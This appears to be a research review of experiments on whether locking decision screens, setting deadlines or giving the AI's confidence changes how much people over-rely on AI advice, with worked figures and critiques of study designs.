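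Attempts to replicate Epley and Gilovich's work also weaken the idea that people adjust further when they have more mental resources. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication of the 2006 study and one with mixed results. The failed replication tested whether warning people about anchoring makes them adjust more, and found evidence that it doesn't. The mixed one, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues' *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (2024), found that anchoring was robust, but no weaker in people who enjoy effortful thinking and no stronger in people whose minds were busy with something else.

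None of this rules out locks for AI advice. The anchors in this research are mostly arbitrary numbers, whereas advice is usually informative, so people have good reason to stay close to it. But a designer can't assume from the theory that a lock will help, and has to look at experiments with advice.

### Agreement as a measure of anchoring

Rastogi and colleagues ran the main experiments of this kind. To measure anchoring on an AI's prediction, they used an odds formula in which the advice has an exponent, β, and a value above 1 represents anchoring. The same formula can describe other biases. For example, an exponent above 1 on the prior belief represents confirmation bias, and a strongly negative β represents the weak evidence effect, in which weak support for an option pushes people towards the opposite one.

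Nobody can observe β directly, so Rastogi and colleagues measure how often people agree with the AI. They assume that the advice is only a label, such as "fail", and that the person thinks the label is more likely to be right than wrong. The advice then counts in favour of the labelled option, and it counts for more as β rises if everything else stays the same. The person therefore agrees with the AI in some cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. If β grew without limit, the person would agree every time. At β = 1, the person agrees as often as the evidence warrants, which may still be very often.

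Agreement can also change while β stays at 1, which matters for what a lock achieves. One reason is that agreement depends on what people believe about the AI. To induce anchoring, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was right 85% of the time and chose practice cases to match. A participant who believes that figure should give each prediction odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.7 to 1, and disagree only when the other evidence is stronger. In the main part of the experiment, the predictions were right 58.3% of the time, which gives odds of only 1.4 to 1. Participants who followed a lot of wrong advice may therefore have reasoned correctly from the false figure they were given.

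How much of the case people have had time to read also matters. Suppose a student's file contains ten facts, each favouring "pass" by 1.2 to 1. The AI recommends "fail", which the participant counts as 5.7 to 1 evidence for "fail". After four facts, the evidence for "pass" is only 2.1 to 1, so the participant sides with the AI. After all ten, it is 6.2 to 1, so the participant disagrees. Disagreement has risen with time even though the participant never gave the advice too much weight.

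A lock may reduce bias or just get people to finish reading, and a designer may be happy with either. But if it mostly gets people to finish reading, it should last only as long as they need to read the material.

### Extra time with planted errors

In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. They practised on 15 students, learning the correct answer after each one, and then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen.

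Eight of those 36 predictions were planted errors, which the paper calls probe trials, and the other 28 were the AI's own. The experimenters took students for whom the AI was right, with a stated probability between 60% and 80%, and showed participants the opposite prediction. They wanted errors that participants knew enough to spot, but few enough that people would not give up on the AI.

Every participant judged nine students at each of four trial lengths: 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds. The order of the lengths was random, and each block of nine contained two planted errors. Participants could not go on to the next student until the time ran out.

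Participants disagreed with 48% of the planted errors at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results for all four lengths and estimated that each extra second raised the disagreement rate by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Over the whole range, that is an increase of 15 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 27. The data are limited, because each of the four percentages is based on 94 decisions, two from each participant, and there were only eight planted cases.

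On the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, whatever the trial length. This is partly encouraging for locks, because most of these predictions were right and people with more time did not start rejecting them. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people caught more wrong advice but apparently also followed less of the right advice. There is no sign of that trade-off here.

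However, the AI also made mistakes of its own. If 58.3% of the 36 predictions were right and all eight planted ones were wrong, then 21 of the other 28 were right and 7 were wrong. Participants disagreed with fewer than 3 of those 28 on average, so they followed at least 60% of the AI's own mistakes even if every disagreement was justified. An extra 15 seconds did not change how often they disagreed. Rastogi and colleagues take this as a sign that participants knew no more than the AI and had nothing to add.

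The planted errors were easy to catch because they were made to contradict the facts on the screen. An AI's genuine mistakes tend to come when the facts are misleading, as when a student with good attendance and no past failures fails anyway. Looking at the same ten facts for longer won't reveal that. A lock should therefore help more with errors that contradict what the person can see, such as those from a software fault or a mistyped field, than with errors that come from the limits of the data. Experienced teachers might do better than these participants on genuine mistakes, because they know things that aren't on the screen, but the experiment only included people who had done 15 practice cases.

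The benefit of a lock depends on how common the catchable errors are. In this experiment they made up 22% of the cases, so catching 19 percentage points more of them raised accuracy by about 4 points. If a firm processes 1,000 invoices and 10 contain errors of this kind, going from 10 to 25 seconds per invoice would catch about two more of them and take just over four extra hours in total.

### Lock or deadline

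Rastogi and colleagues describe the trial length as a lock, since nobody could move on early. They don't say whether a trial also closed when the time was up, but several details suggest that it did. They call the time "allocated", and they ran a short pilot study and chose lengths meant to range from necessary to sufficient. No answer came later than 25 seconds. They also report that participants kept reasonably well to the four different lengths, which would mean little if people could carry on past a 10-second limit.

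If trials did close when the time ran out, the experiment mixes the effect of holding people on a case with the effect of rushing them. Take a participant who would normally spend 18 seconds on a student. A 10-second trial takes away 8 of those seconds, and a 25-second trial adds 7. So more than half of the 15-second difference between the conditions is relief from time pressure, and only the rest is extra time on the case. The improvement from 48% to 67% could mean that keeping people for 25 seconds makes them more critical, or equally that rushing them through in 10 seconds makes them accept whatever the AI predicts.

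If the first reading is right, a firm should lock the screen. If the second is right, it should stop setting quotas that leave its clerks 10 seconds per invoice, and a lock would add nothing for clerks who already take the time they need. Both readings could be partly true. Only 15 of the 47 participants said they frequently used all of the time, so the 25-second trials probably did work as a lock for many participants.

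The experiment shows that people catch more planted errors in 25 seconds than in 10. It had no group working at its own pace, so it leaves open whether a lock helps people who are free to take as long as they like. If such a group had disagreed with 67% of the planted errors, the 25-second lock would have gained nothing over leaving people alone, whereas a rate of 48% would have shown that the lock helped.

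### Giving more time where the AI is less sure

Even if more time per case helps, few workplaces can spare it for every case. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of companies that monitor tens of thousands of invoices a day for fraud, where flagging even a small share can overwhelm the experts who check them. Their second question is therefore how to divide a fixed amount of time among many cases.

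Ideally, people would spend their time on the cases where the advice is wrong and accept the rest quickly. Nobody knows in advance which cases those are, but many AI systems estimate the probability that their own prediction is right. Rastogi and colleagues use this estimate, which they call the AI's confidence, to split the cases into two classes, with the dividing line at 75%. They then make one assumption about the accuracy of the person's final decisions:

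- When the AI's confidence is low, accuracy stays the same or rises as the person gets more time.
- When its confidence is high, accuracy stays the same or falls as the person gets more time.

The rule follows almost at once. Take a second away from a high-confidence case and give it to a low-confidence one. By the assumption, accuracy can't fall on either. Repeat this until the high-confidence cases are down to the shortest time allowed. The time for each low-confidence case is then whatever the budget leaves:

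time per low-confidence case = (average time per case − shortest time × share of high-confidence cases) ÷ share of low-confidence cases

With an average of 17.5 seconds, a minimum of 10 and an even split between high- and low-confidence cases, each low-confidence case gets (17.5 − 5) ÷ 0.5 = 25 seconds. If only one case in five is low-confidence, each of those gets (17.5 − 8) ÷ 0.2 = 47.5 seconds. In theory the minimum could be zero, which would mean accepting the AI's confident predictions without checking them. Rastogi and colleagues recommend keeping it above zero, because the AI's confidence may be wrong.

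The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, and they give two arguments for it. A person with no time can only take the AI's answer, so accuracy starts at the AI's level. With more time, the person relies more on their own knowledge, and accuracy moves towards what they would achieve alone. If the person is better than the AI on the low-confidence cases and worse on the high-confidence ones, more time raises accuracy on the former and lowers it on the latter, as the assumption requires. This argument is sound, but it applies only to people whose knowledge is strong exactly where the AI's is weak.

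Their other argument is less convincing. They say that with more time, people disagree with both right and wrong advice at least as often as before, and that wrong advice is more common when the AI's confidence is low, so the gains there outweigh the losses. But in a choice between two options, an AI whose confidence matches its accuracy is right at least half the time even when its confidence is low. If it is right on 60% of its low-confidence cases, extra time has to raise people's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when the advice is wrong for every point it lowers their accuracy when the advice is right, just to break even. The required gain is smaller when confidence is lower, but extra time may still not produce it.

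The first experiment doesn't give much support to the high-confidence half of the assumption either. More time had no visible effect on how often people agreed with the AI's own predictions, which were mostly right. The assumption allows for no change, so this result is compatible with it, but it suggests that cutting time on confident predictions saves time without making anyone more accurate.

### The rule tested on 479 people

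For the second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 479 people from Mechanical Turk and kept the same task and training. Participants saw all ten facts about each student, but the researchers trained the AI on only seven so that participants would have information it lacked. The three missing facts were weekly study hours, evenings out with friends, and enrolment in extra support.

Each participant judged 40 students, and the AI had low confidence on 20 of them. It was right 60% of the time overall and 70% of the time when its confidence was high, so it must have been right on only about half of the low-confidence students. That is no better than chance, so participants had the most reason to ignore the AI on those 20.

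The experimenters randomly assigned participants to five groups. One worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per student. The other four saw the AI's prediction and had an average of 17.5 seconds per student. The table shows how each group's time was divided, and its accuracy on all 40 students and on those where the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

| Group | Time per student | Accuracy, all students | Accuracy, wrong low-confidence advice |
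|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 17.5 s | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 s or 25 s, at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Rule alone | 25 s if confidence was low, 10 s if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule plus the AI's confidence | as above, with "low" or "high" on screen | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The rule failed to raise accuracy in this experiment. Overall accuracy hardly varied between groups, and none of the groups with AI help did better than the people who worked alone. The group that followed the rule and saw the AI's confidence was significantly more accurate than the AI alone, which was 60% accurate, but its lead over the other AI-assisted groups could easily have been due to chance.

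The last column is more informative. The group with the rule alone had 25 seconds for each of these students and got 37.5% right. The group without AI also had 25 seconds and got 61.8% right. Both groups had the same facts, so the 24-point gap comes from having seen a wrong prediction, and 25 seconds was not enough time to get over it.

These figures also allow a rough check on the first experiment, which no one seems to have replicated directly. On low-confidence students, the rule gave people 7.5 seconds more than both the constant-time group and the random-time group's average. At 0.01 per second, that should have raised accuracy on wrong advice by about 7.5 points. The actual gains were 1.1 and 1.3 points. Effects this small fall within the first experiment's wide interval, but only at the very bottom. The group without AI showed that participants knew enough to disagree. However, the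 AI's errors here came from missing information, not from reversed predictions as in the first experiment.

The rule also had the side effect of lowering agreement with the AI's confident predictions. The group with the rule alone agreed with them less often than the other groups did, 84% of the time compared with about 88% under constant and random time. Rastogi and colleagues had expected people to agree readily with these predictions when they had only 10 seconds. The researchers suspect that participants came to distrust the AI because they got long trials only when its advice was poor. Participants spent most of their time looking at its worst predictions, so they may have concluded that it was worse than it was. A timer that varies from case to case may change what people think of the AI, even if nobody tells them why it varies.

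#### Time and the confidence label

Showing the AI's confidence on the screen was the only change that clearly helped when the AI gave wrong advice with low confidence. Accuracy in those cases rose to 43.8%, significantly higher than in the other AI-assisted groups. This closed about a quarter of the gap between the rule alone and no AI. Rastogi and colleagues see this as support for allocating time by confidence, provided that people know the reason for it.

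The experiment can't show whether time contributed to this result, because people saw the label only when the rule allocated their time, never with constant or random time. Reading "low" may make people doubt a prediction however long they have, or the label may work only when they also have time to act on the doubt. The label may also have prevented the distrust that the rule produced on its own, by explaining why some trials were longer. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the label from that of the time allocation.

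Another group that had 17.5 seconds for every student and saw the label would have helped a lot to separate the label's effect from the timing rule's. If that group had also reached about 44%, the label would explain the whole gain. This seems the more likely outcome because the timing rule did almost nothing without the label, but it is still a guess. The difference matters to designers because they can show the AI's confidence without making users wait.

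### Minimum times in later experiments

Srinivasan and Thomason made trusting participants pause for 10 seconds after the advice appeared, which is a cleaner example of a minimum decision time. They describe no deadline, so relief from time pressure can't explain the reduction in overreliance. But the interface also asked participants to consider the advice carefully, which may have caused some of the reduction, and no group got the pause without that request.

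There was also no group that got the pause on every question, which is how most designers would use it. Another experiment in the same study gives a hint that this would work less well. The AI gave written reasons for its advice, and participants could not answer until 15 seconds after the advice had appeared. When this happened only at moments of low trust, people rejected correct advice less often and made more accurate decisions. When the reasons appeared on every question, the benefits were smaller or absent, and a group of doctors became less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw the reasons every time met many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. That explanation doesn't involve the lock, but people could also get used to a lock.

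The 15-second lock also complicates the study's findings on explanations. The comparison group got neither the explanations nor the lock, so some of the improvement that the researchers credit to explanations may come from the extra time. If so, the lock had the opposite effect to the 10-second pause, because it led distrustful people to accept more of the advice. This would make sense if people spend a forced wait on whatever is in front of them. They may go back to the question if they see only a verdict, but will probably read a paragraph supporting the verdict if there is one.

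A lock that switches on only at moments of high trust is also hard to build. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants to rate their trust after every question. When they tried to estimate trust from past answers instead, none of their five methods reliably detected when it was high.

#### How long people take when nobody makes them wait

A fixed lock is more likely to delay people when the AI agrees with them than when it disagrees. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion, and decided again. The second decision took them 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first as when it disagreed. If someone spends 20 seconds on a disagreement, they would spend about 11 on an agreement, so a 15-second lock would add about 4 seconds to the agreement and nothing to the disagreement.

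A lock on cases where the person agrees with the AI gives them a few more seconds to notice a mistake that both have made. Locking these cases seems backwards, since there is no disagreement to resolve, but people rush through them and have little reason to look for a mistake when no competing answer is in view. This reasoning applies most clearly to designs that ask for a first answer. With a plain minimum decision time, the person may not have formed an answer by the time the advice appears.

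Explanations also change how long a lock needs to be. Participants took 1.9 times as long with the important features of the case highlighted as they did with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. A ten-second lock may leave time to think after a one-word verdict but end before the person has finished reading a paragraph.

Spending longer on a decision doesn't always make people more independent of the AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated longer than those facing lower stakes, and they also tended to defer more often to the AI when it was wrong. Participants chose how long to take and the stakes differed, so this doesn't show that a lock would make people rely more on wrong advice. Someone afraid of a serious mistake may spend the extra seconds looking for reasons to trust the AI.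 An employer who tracks only how long clerks spend on each invoice couldn't tell this from careful checking. To find out whether the lock was working, the employer would need to plant known errors, as Rastogi and colleagues did.

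## What time pressure does to reliance on AI

Time pressure can make people rely on AI advice more or less. They may accept the advice unchecked because that takes almost no time, or they may have too little time to read it and stay with what they already thought. This complicates the case for slowing people down, which is often based on experiments that hurry them. It assumes that if people follow more wrong advice when they have less time, they will follow less of it when they have more.

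Which of these happens probably depends on whether time runs short before or after the person has made a decision. A clerk who opens an invoice that the AI has already marked "fraudulent", and has ten seconds to decide, will find it quickest to follow the verdict. But a clerk who has already decided to pay, and gets the verdict with three seconds left, will find it quicker to stick with that decision.

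### Advice on the screen from the start

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online participants to act as doctors treating aliens. For each alien, participants saw its symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some rules required them to work out an intermediate condition first, such as low blood pressure. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but less good one scored 0.5, and the rest scored 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the less good one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have averaged 0.70.

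Two clocks created the time pressure. One counted down to the end of the session. The other counted down the recommended 60 seconds per alien, then turned red and ran into negative numbers, but participants could keep working. The researchers defined overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when a better one existed.

In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them. Each table cell gives the result without the clocks first, then with them.

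| Group | Time per alien | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 s → 44 s | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown with the alien | 76 s → 41 s | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 s → 55 s | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture of the above | 76 s → 54 s | 0.73 → 0.73 | 50% → 44% |

The increase from 41% to 59% is the best evidence that a deadline makes people accept advice without checking it. The increase is statistically significant and occurred when the advice was on the screen from the start.

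Those participants lost very little accuracy. The AI's advice was suboptimal for 40% of the aliens, so following an extra 18% of that advice affected about 7 aliens in 100, and some of those answers still earned half marks. People without AI lost 15 points of accuracy. Under time pressure they scored 0.51, well below the 0.70 that anyone could get by accepting every recommendation, so people in a hurry had good reason to rely on the AI more. Participants who saw the advice immediately scored roughly 65 points an hour under time pressure, compared with 36 without it. A hospital with a full waiting room might accept that tradeoff, even though more patients would get the wrong medicine.

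The smaller experiment, with 159 people, found a much smaller effect of time pressure. Participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without clocks. When the advice appeared with the alien, overreliance was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues think people who had worked against the clock kept up the pace after it disappeared. People also speed up with practice, but that can't explain the whole pattern. Both experiments gave people 20 minutes on the task, yet those who saw the advice at once took 48 seconds per alien without clocks in this experiment and 76 seconds in the larger one. The short shifts may also have made people feel hurried. If habits of speed do persist, clerks probably won't start checking advice more carefully the day after a firm drops its quota.

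Several other experiments find that people do worse with less time, but lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more overreliance. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey in which participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. Participants agreed with many wrong recommendations, but time pressure affected their performance whether or not they had an automated aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure, mostly because people missed more targets. Participants were also slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

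Salatino and colleagues also describe a study by Tatasciore and Loft that deals more directly with advice. Participants accepted or rejected automated suggestions for sending unmanned vehicles on missions, and they caught the system's errors less often when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25.

### Advice that arrives after a first answer

The results change when people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people could look at a case before giving a first answer and how long they had to give a final answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to give the final answer. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task.

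This is the opposite of the result with the aliens, and it fits the idea that a deadline can stop people from using advice. Cao and colleagues found that participants generally stuck to their first answers. To change an answer, a person has to read the AI's suggestion, compare it with their own answer and decide that the AI is more likely to be right, and someone with only a moment left may not have time to do this. If so, a minimum decision time after the advice would lead people to follow the AI more, which would help when the advice is right and increase overreliance when it is wrong.

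In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice overrelied on it somewhat more under time pressure (44%) than without time pressure (36%). This increase was 10 points smaller than the increase among participants who saw the advice immediately, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, based on the paper's margins of error. Under time pressure, participants who answered first overrelied less than those who saw the advice immediately (44% against 59%), but the experiment doesn't show that answering first protects people from the effect of time pressure.

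#### Hurrying the look at the evidence

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only how long participants could see the evidence. The 129 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, as a passport officer does, and the photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again with the photographs still hidden. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

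The system's verdict improved accuracy at all three viewing times, and most at the shortest. People should rely on a more accurate system in this way, and participants could have relied on it even more, since on average they still did worse than the system alone. On the pairs that the system got wrong, participants became less accurate after seeing its verdict at every viewing time. There were only two such pairs per viewing time, so the experiment provides little evidence about how overreliance varied with time. But wrong verdicts swayed even participants who had 10 seconds, when people matching faces at their own pace usually take 5 or 6.

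An earlier version of the experiment with a different set of faces produced the same pattern, but the effects weren't significant. Hua and colleagues suspect that participants were already too accurate for the system to help much.

#### A limit that people did not need to hurry for

For *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) recruited 302 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are only about 55% accurate at this, little better than chance. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answers. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw either highlights of the words that influenced it or an explanation written by ChatGPT.

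Every participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. In the baseline scheme, a correct answer earned a bonus of $0.50. In another, each wrong answer also cost $0.80. In the timed scheme, a correct answer earned the bonus only if given within 30 seconds.

Participants took 20 seconds on average in the timed scheme and 30 seconds in the baseline scheme, so most didn't use all the time they had. Under time pressure, their reliance on the AI got worse with both kinds of explanation, and significantly worse with the ChatGPT explanations. They less often corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right, and less often kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

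Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the AI. This would explain why participants switched to wrong advice more often, but they also switched to right advice less often, and people who accept advice unchecked should switch to right advice more often. The drop suggests that some participants were ignoring the advice or choosing almost at random. In the paper's statistical model, pressure was associated with less resistance to wrong advice but had no clear effect on how often people accepted right advice, so the model supports only the increase in overreliance.

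There is little data on this. Half of the AI's advice was wrong, so only four reviews in each scheme came with correct advice. Someone who is right 55% of the time alone would have got about two of those four wrong at first, so the advice could have corrected only about two answers. An AI that is wrong half the time also gives people no reason to follow it, whatever their deadline. With a more accurate AI, the people who "just went with it" might have benefited from the time limit.

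In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated cell percentages in pathology images with AI advice. Their average reliance, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Each average covers 280 decisions and combines correct and incorrect advice, so the difference is weak evidence that people rely more on AI when hurried.

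### Paying for every second

Many workplaces set no deadline for each case but penalize slow work. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, reproduced this with a queue of simulated customers, each waiting for a participant to recommend a joke. Participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes and chose one of eight others. They earned money for picking a joke the customer liked, and more if the customer got it soon after joining the queue.

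In the busy version, a customer arrived every 8 seconds on average. If a participant spent 10 seconds on each, the line would grow by one person every 40 seconds, and the participant would lose money on everyone in it. Participants could click a button to get advice from an algorithm. According to Snyder and colleagues' instructions, that click both revealed the algorithm's choice and selected it for submission, even if the participant only wanted to see it.

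Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the queue was busy and when the algorithm was good. Those with the good algorithm made better recommendations than people with no algorithm, so their extra reliance helped. Those with the poor algorithm did slightly worse than people without one.

Even when customers were piling up, many participants spent time deciding whether to trust the algorithm. Participants worked faster than people with no algorithm only when the queue was busy and the algorithm was good, although they would have earned more by speeding up in every version. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a news article about the research, reports roughly 400 participants and describes workers as averse to using the advice to make fast decisions.

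The queue also affected reliance through learning, separately from any skipping of checks. An earlier version of the research, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), found that a busy queue raised reliance more and more as the session went on, because it gave people more experience of the algorithm and more feedback on it. Participants saw what they earned from each customer straight after serving them, so those who served more customers learned more about the algorithm. Part of the difference between busy and quiet workers in such an experiment therefore comes from what they have learned, and making busy workers wait would not remove that knowledge.

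### Four seconds to launch an attack

Salatino and colleagues are among the few who tested professionals. They had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios an attack was clearly right, in some it was clearly wrong, and in others it would kill enemies but also endanger civilians or infrastructure. Participants had 15 seconds per decision in some blocks and 4 in others before the next scenario began. Sometimes an AI recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario.

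The researchers expected people with less time to rely more on the AI and to decide differently as a result, but they report that the time limit had no effect on how often participants attacked. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clear cases for attack, 1.8% of the clear cases against, and 60% of the dilemmas. The clear cases were so easy that a shorter limit could hardly have made decisions in them worse.

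Salatino and colleagues found that participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions with a 4-second time limit than with a 15-second one. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average fell from 73.3 to 70.8. The AI's presence had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75.2 to 69.1. The researchers interpret the effect of the time limit as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance, but feeling less responsible isn't the same as following wrong advice, and they don't report how often participants followed the AI's recommendations. Four seconds may also have been too short for the AI to matter much, since participants had to take in the scenario before the recommendation appeared and then read the recommendation.

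### From deadlines to delays

These experiments suggest that time pressure tends to make people follow more AI advice, both good and bad, when they see it right away. When people answer before seeing the advice, time pressure may make them follow more or less of it. To conclude that extra time would reverse the effect, we would also have to assume that each added second helps about as much as each lost second hurts.

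Van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from an AI or a human, for the master's thesis *Under Pressure*. Van Rossum analysed their choices with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally drifts towards the right answer with a lot of random variation, and the person decides when it reaches a threshold on either side. Advice mainly moved the starting point of the tally, giving one answer a head start. Under time pressure, people start closer to a decision or settle for a lower threshold, so the head start from advice counts for more.

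The standard formula for this model gives the chance of a right answer when the advice is wrong:

chance = (1 − e^(−2v(B − s))) ÷ (1 − e^(−4vB))

Here v is the strength of the evidence, B is the threshold, and s is the head start that the advice gives to the wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that v and s are both 0.5. A person with a threshold of 2 rejects the wrong advice 79% of the time. If a deadline forces the threshold down to 1, the rate falls to 46%. If extra time raises the threshold to 3, the rate rises to 92%. Lowering the threshold by 1 therefore changes the rate more than raising it by 1 does (33 points versus 13). If the evidence is misleading, v is negative and a higher threshold makes the person more likely to accept the wrong advice.

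Even the 13-point gain assumes that people demand more evidence when they have extra time. A screen lock doesn't make them do so, because someone who has already seen enough evidence to decide can just wait for the lock to end.

Less time isn't always bad for judgment. In Van Rossum's study, participants with enough time were biased against an AI that was right 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced that bias and did not make people rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time.

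Deadlines also affect people in ways other than reducing their time. Swaroop and colleagues' clocks imposed no penalty, and Haduong and Smith's participants finished with ten seconds to spare, yet both groups changed how they used the advice. Haduong and Smith compare their participants' behaviour to choking, a drop in performance under high pressure that is often attributed to anxiety. If some of the harm comes from anxiety about the clock, giving another ten seconds to people without a clock won't produce an equal benefit, because they have no such anxiety to relieve.

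#### People who took or got more time

Haduong and Smith's participants took more time when wrong answers cost them money, spending 40% longer on their first answer than in the baseline scheme and 10% longer considering the advice. Their accuracy hardly changed, rising slightly when the advice came without an explanation and falling slightly when ChatGPT had written one. They slowed down to avoid losing money rather than because a timer made them wait, so if anything they had more reason to use the time well. But the task involved hotel reviews, which may give readers too little information for more thought to help.

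The most informative evidence comes from a chatbot study, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), which gave 393 people a set of documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness and took conflicting sides on a civic question. Participants had either 10 minutes, which the researchers considered insufficient, or 30 minutes to reach a decision and justify it in an essay. Within each time limit, some could use the chatbot for the first third, some for the last third, some throughout, and some not at all.

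With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began on their own. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own wrote better essays, whether they got the chatbot for the last 10 minutes or not at all. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved their essays but did little for the essays of people who had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered the documents less well, which suggests that they hadn't absorbed them.

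The same extra time can therefore help a lot before people see the advice and very little afterwards. Withholding advice can also backfire under a fixed deadline, because people who waited nearly seven of their 10 minutes for the chatbot did worse than those who had it at once. But Zhi and colleagues measured essay quality, and an essay can be poor without repeating the chatbot's errors. The experiment also doesn't show what a compulsory 45 minutes would do, because 30 minutes was already enough time.

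#### Where slowing people down might work

Inferring the effects of delays from those of deadlines is most plausible for people who hurry when they don't need to. Haduong and Smith expect that slowing their participants down would have helped, since the participants had time to spare. They base this on Swaroop and colleagues' finding about heavy overreliers, the half of participants who followed the most bad advice. Heavy overreliers who got a random mixture of help under time pressure scored 55% on hard aliens when the advice came with the alien and 70% when they had to answer before seeing the advice.

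That comparison comes from an exploratory analysis of part of the data, and having to answer first makes a person do some work, which a timer doesn't. Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who overrelied more answered faster. These people may answer quickly because they trust the AI and need only a few seconds to accept its answer, so making them wait wouldn't necessarily reduce their trust or their overreliance.

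Where people hurry needlessly, employers can also remove the time pressure, which is simpler than imposing a delay. Haduong and Smith's participants rushed when their bonus depended on a 30-second limit, and without the limit they chose to take ten seconds longer.

### Testing both directions in one experiment

An experiment could settle this by giving three groups the same cases and the same advice. One group would have a deadline that allowed less time than people normally take, one would work at its own pace, and one would have to spend longer than normal on each case. The experimenters would first need to time people working freely to set the deadline and the minimum time.

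A study comparing a deadline with a lock also needs a group working at its own pace, because otherwise a harmful deadline looks the same as a helpful lock. Suppose overreliance is 59% with the deadline and 41% at people's own pace, as in the alien task. If it is also 41% with the lock, the extra time doesn't help and only the deadline does harm. If it is 32%, the lock helps. If it is 50%, people are using the wait to convince themselves that the AI is right.

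Each group would also need a matching group that works without AI, to separate the effect of time on people's own judgment from its effect on how they use advice. The AI in the study should be right about as often as one in actual use, because a design that makes people reject more advice looks better when more of the advice is wrong.

The experiment would need about 140 people in each group that gets advice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point drop in overreliance, half the size of the rise Swaroop and colleagues found. Their study had about 46 people in each group with AI. The estimate of 140 assumes that individual overreliance rates would vary as much as they did in that study, where the margins of error imply a standard deviation of around 27 percentage points.

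No published experiment with AI advice seems to have compared people who were rushed, people who were made to wait, and people who worked at their own pace. Rastogi and colleagues gave people either 10 or 25 seconds but had no group that worked at its own pace. Zhi and colleagues came closest by varying both when the chatbot was available and how long people had, but neither time limit made anyone stay longer than they wanted to. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment without AI advice in which some participants had to apply rules quickly and others had to wait before they could go on. Only those who waited had to justify their answers in writing, so the effects of waiting and writing can't be separated.

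Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a trial in August 2026, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, in which 400 people count objects in images with help from an AI that is right two times in three. The penalty for a wrong answer varies between groups, but everyone has the same fixed time for each image, so the trial won't show how time pressure affects reliance on AI either.

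## What users infer from a slow answer

A delay gives people time to think, but they may also read meaning into it. A clerk who waits 20 seconds for a verdict on an invoice may conclude that the system is working hard, that the invoice is difficult, or that the software has a fault. Each conclusion could change how readily the clerk accepts the verdict, even if the clerk doesn't think about the invoice while waiting. So an experiment that finds less overreliance after a delay hasn't necessarily shown that people thought harder about the case.

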